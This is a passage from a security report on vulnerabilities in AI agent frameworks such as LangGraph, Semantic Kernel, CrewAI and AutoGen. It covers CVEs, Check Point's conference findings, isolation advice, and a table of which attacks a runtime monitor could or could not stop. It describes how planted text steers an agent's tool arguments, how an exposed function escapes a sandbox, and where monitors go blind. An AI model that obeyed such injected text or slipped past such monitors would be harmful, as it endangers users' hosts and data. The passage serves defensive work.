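The other flaw involved Semantic Kernel's sandbox, an isolated cloud environment where it can run an agent's Python code. A helper function copies files from the sandbox to the host computer. In the .NET version, someone had accidentally marked this function as a tool, so the model could call it and specify where on the host to save the file. An attacker could use it to put a program where the host would later run it. A similar function for uploads could copy private files from the host into the sandbox. Microsoft removed the download function from the model's tools and added a check on where the developer's own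 code can save files.

| Flaw | Kind of bug | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph with SQLite (CVE-2025-67644) | SQL injection | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
| LangGraph with Redis (CVE-2026-27022) | Query injection | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |
| LangGraph, loading saved state (CVE-2026-28277) | Unsafe deserialization | langgraph 1.0.10; Porat's timeline gives langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1 |
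| Semantic Kernel search (CVE-2026-26030) | Code injection | Python version 1.39.4 |
| Semantic Kernel file download (CVE-2026-25592) | Internal function exposed as a tool, with no check on the destination | .NET version 1.71.0 |

### The Black Hat findings

Porat and Shahar Tal, who leads Check Point's work on agent security, presented a wider set of findings on August 5, 2026, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Their talk, whose title began "No tools required" according to a preview by the security company Straiker, was about what attackers can do through a framework after a successful prompt injection, even if the agent has no dangerous tools.

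Accounts of Check Point's research give different totals. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) reports eleven flaws in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit, but the article is secondhand and appears to be machine-written. Tal said in a Nexus Podcast interview, *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, that the research had produced 21 reported findings and 12 CVE entries. His figures may include flaws in Cloudflare's software, which he and Porat covered in a separate talk.

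None of these accounts explains the AutoGen flaw. The podcast's description names AutoGen among the affected frameworks, but Tal did not mention it when he listed the ones they had audited. AutoGen's users cannot tell from this coverage how serious the flaw is or whether a fix exists, which is a particular problem because the framework is in maintenance mode.

In LangChain, an attacker could use harmless-looking data to create a Python object of their choice when the framework loaded that data from storage. CrewAI extracted text from documents with an old PDF library that also processed fonts, images and other content, which exposed agents to an old flaw whenever they read a PDF. Tal thinks CrewAI's developers did not realize the library did this extra processing.

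Callahan reports that in Microsoft Agent Framework, one user could plant data that ran code when another user rewound a session. Microsoft paid a $10,000 bounty for the finding. According to Tal, Microsoft also overhauled the framework's state storage before general release. Callahan also reports that in Google's kit, anyone who could reach a built-in development assistant over the network could run code without logging in. Google at first refused to call this a bug and later fixed part of it.

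Tal described most of the problems as types of bug that developers have understood for 20 years, and said most were simple to fix.

### Which attacks could a monitor have stopped?

The table covers a runtime monitor that has access to every tool call, its arguments and the history of the run, but not to what happens inside the tools or elsewhere on the computer.

| Case | What the monitor would see | Could a rule have stopped it? |
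|---|---|---|
| AutoJack | A request to open a web page | Only by blocking the page |
| LangGraph's saved state | Nothing | No |
| CrewAI's PDF library | A request to read a document | Only by blocking the document |
| Semantic Kernel search | A search with a strange argument | Yes, with a strict rule about the argument |
| Semantic Kernel file download | Code running in the sandbox, then a file saved to the host | Yes, with a rule about the tool, the destination or the history |

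The file download is the case where a monitor would help most. A rule like FORGE's could stop the agent from saving files to the host after it had read untrusted content. A simpler rule that permits only listed tools would also work, because no developer had meant the function to be a tool. For the same reason, a list of forbidden tools would probably have omitted the function.

The history of the run would be little help against the search flaw, since a hotel agent is supposed to search for hotels. The monitor would have to check the search argument, for example by accepting only cities in the database. A provenance rule would block the search only if someone had classified hotel searches as dangerous. Once the planted code was running, the attacker would no longer need tool calls.

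In AutoJack, the agent opened a page the user had asked for. Restricting the agent to approved sites would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, since Microsoft's scenarios include a malicious comment on a legitimate news site. A monitor that recorded requests to the operating system, as Tether does, might detect the browser connecting to Studio's service. But it would have to cover the browser, and Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on shell commands.

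These cases also differ in how much they depend on a model. The LangGraph flaws could occur in any web application. In AutoJack, the agent brings an outsider's page onto a machine with a vulnerable service. The Semantic Kernel flaws are ordinary coding mistakes too, but attackers could reach them because a model fills in tool arguments after reading text that outsiders may have written. A model that ignored the planted text would have prevented those two attacks.

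Patches fix bugs like these, but they do not stop control-flow hijacking, which can succeed even when the framework's code works as intended. A trajectory-level guarantee therefore needs both a monitor with the right rules and framework code that attackers cannot use to bypass the monitor.

Changing frameworks may not help much with the weaknesses that remain. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same application in CrewAI and AutoGen and ran the same attacks on both in nine scenarios. Most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, poor configuration and unsafe tools, and had little to do with the choice of framework.

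### Isolation, separate identities and low privileges

Developers can also limit the damage from an attack that no rule anticipated. They can give each program only the permissions its job requires (*least privilege*) and isolate it from files, networks and other programs it does not need. They can also give each agent its own account, so it does not act with all the permissions of the developer who started it.

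Microsoft recommends running AutoGen Studio under a low-privilege account, inside a container or a separate user profile, so that an attacker who used AutoJack would control an account with little of value in it. Microsoft also suggests running the browsing agent as a different user, in a container or in a virtual machine. A container or virtual machine with its own network could block the agent's connection to Studio altogether. A different user account alone usually would not, because programs on the same computer can reach the same local services even when they run under different accounts.

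In the applicant task, the company could set its mail server to block the notification agent's account from emailing outside addresses. The mail server would then enforce that part of the policy even if an attacker controlled the whole framework. The company would also have to restrict the computer's other network connections, or the attacker could send the data out another way. Neither measure would stop the attacker from sending the data to the wrong colleague.

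Separate accounts help less if all the agents run in one program. An attacker who takes over that program can use every password and key it holds, even if the developer assigned each one to a different agent. To prevent this, the agents would have to run as separate programs, each with access only to its own keys. Check Point also advises against long-lived keys, since an attacker can keep using a stolen key until someone cancels it.

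Isolation must also meet the requirement of complete mediation. Semantic Kernel's sandbox separated the agent's code from the host, but the download function provided a way around that separation. Tal says he and Porat also broke the isolation between Cloudflare's customers, which let them read other customers' secrets. Even perfect isolation would not protect the data inside the container, as Triedman and colleagues' attack on personal details showed.

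### What a count of bugs leaves out

The number of flaws found, eleven in six frameworks, depends on how hard people have looked, so it isn't a reliable measure of how dangerous the frameworks are. Tal said that he and Porat chose the frameworks because they had seen very little research on them. Several other researchers independently found two of the LangGraph flaws in late 2025, which suggests that more people had started to look. A framework with no disclosed flaws may be secure, or perhaps nobody has examined it.

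Counting flaws also gives equal weight to very different ones. The LangGraph chain required a particular database and an application that let users write their own filters, while the LangChain flaw, by Tal's account, affected agents regardless of which tools they had. Microsoft and Check Point demonstrated these attacks on test systems, so the count does not show how often criminals use them.

Some flaws are missing from public vulnerability counts. Cloudflare rated two of Check Point's findings critical and paid for them, but issued no CVE entry or security advisory. Companies can also run the affected software themselves. Tal warned that a company using an older version might never learn that it needs to update, because automated scanners for vulnerable packages rely on such notices.

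Attackers may have exploited a flaw before the fix was installed. For Semantic Kernel, Microsoft advises checking the whole period in which a vulnerable version was running. It recommends searching the host computer's records for signs such as an agent's program unexpectedly opening a command line, since the agent's transcript might show only an ordinary request, such as a hotel search.
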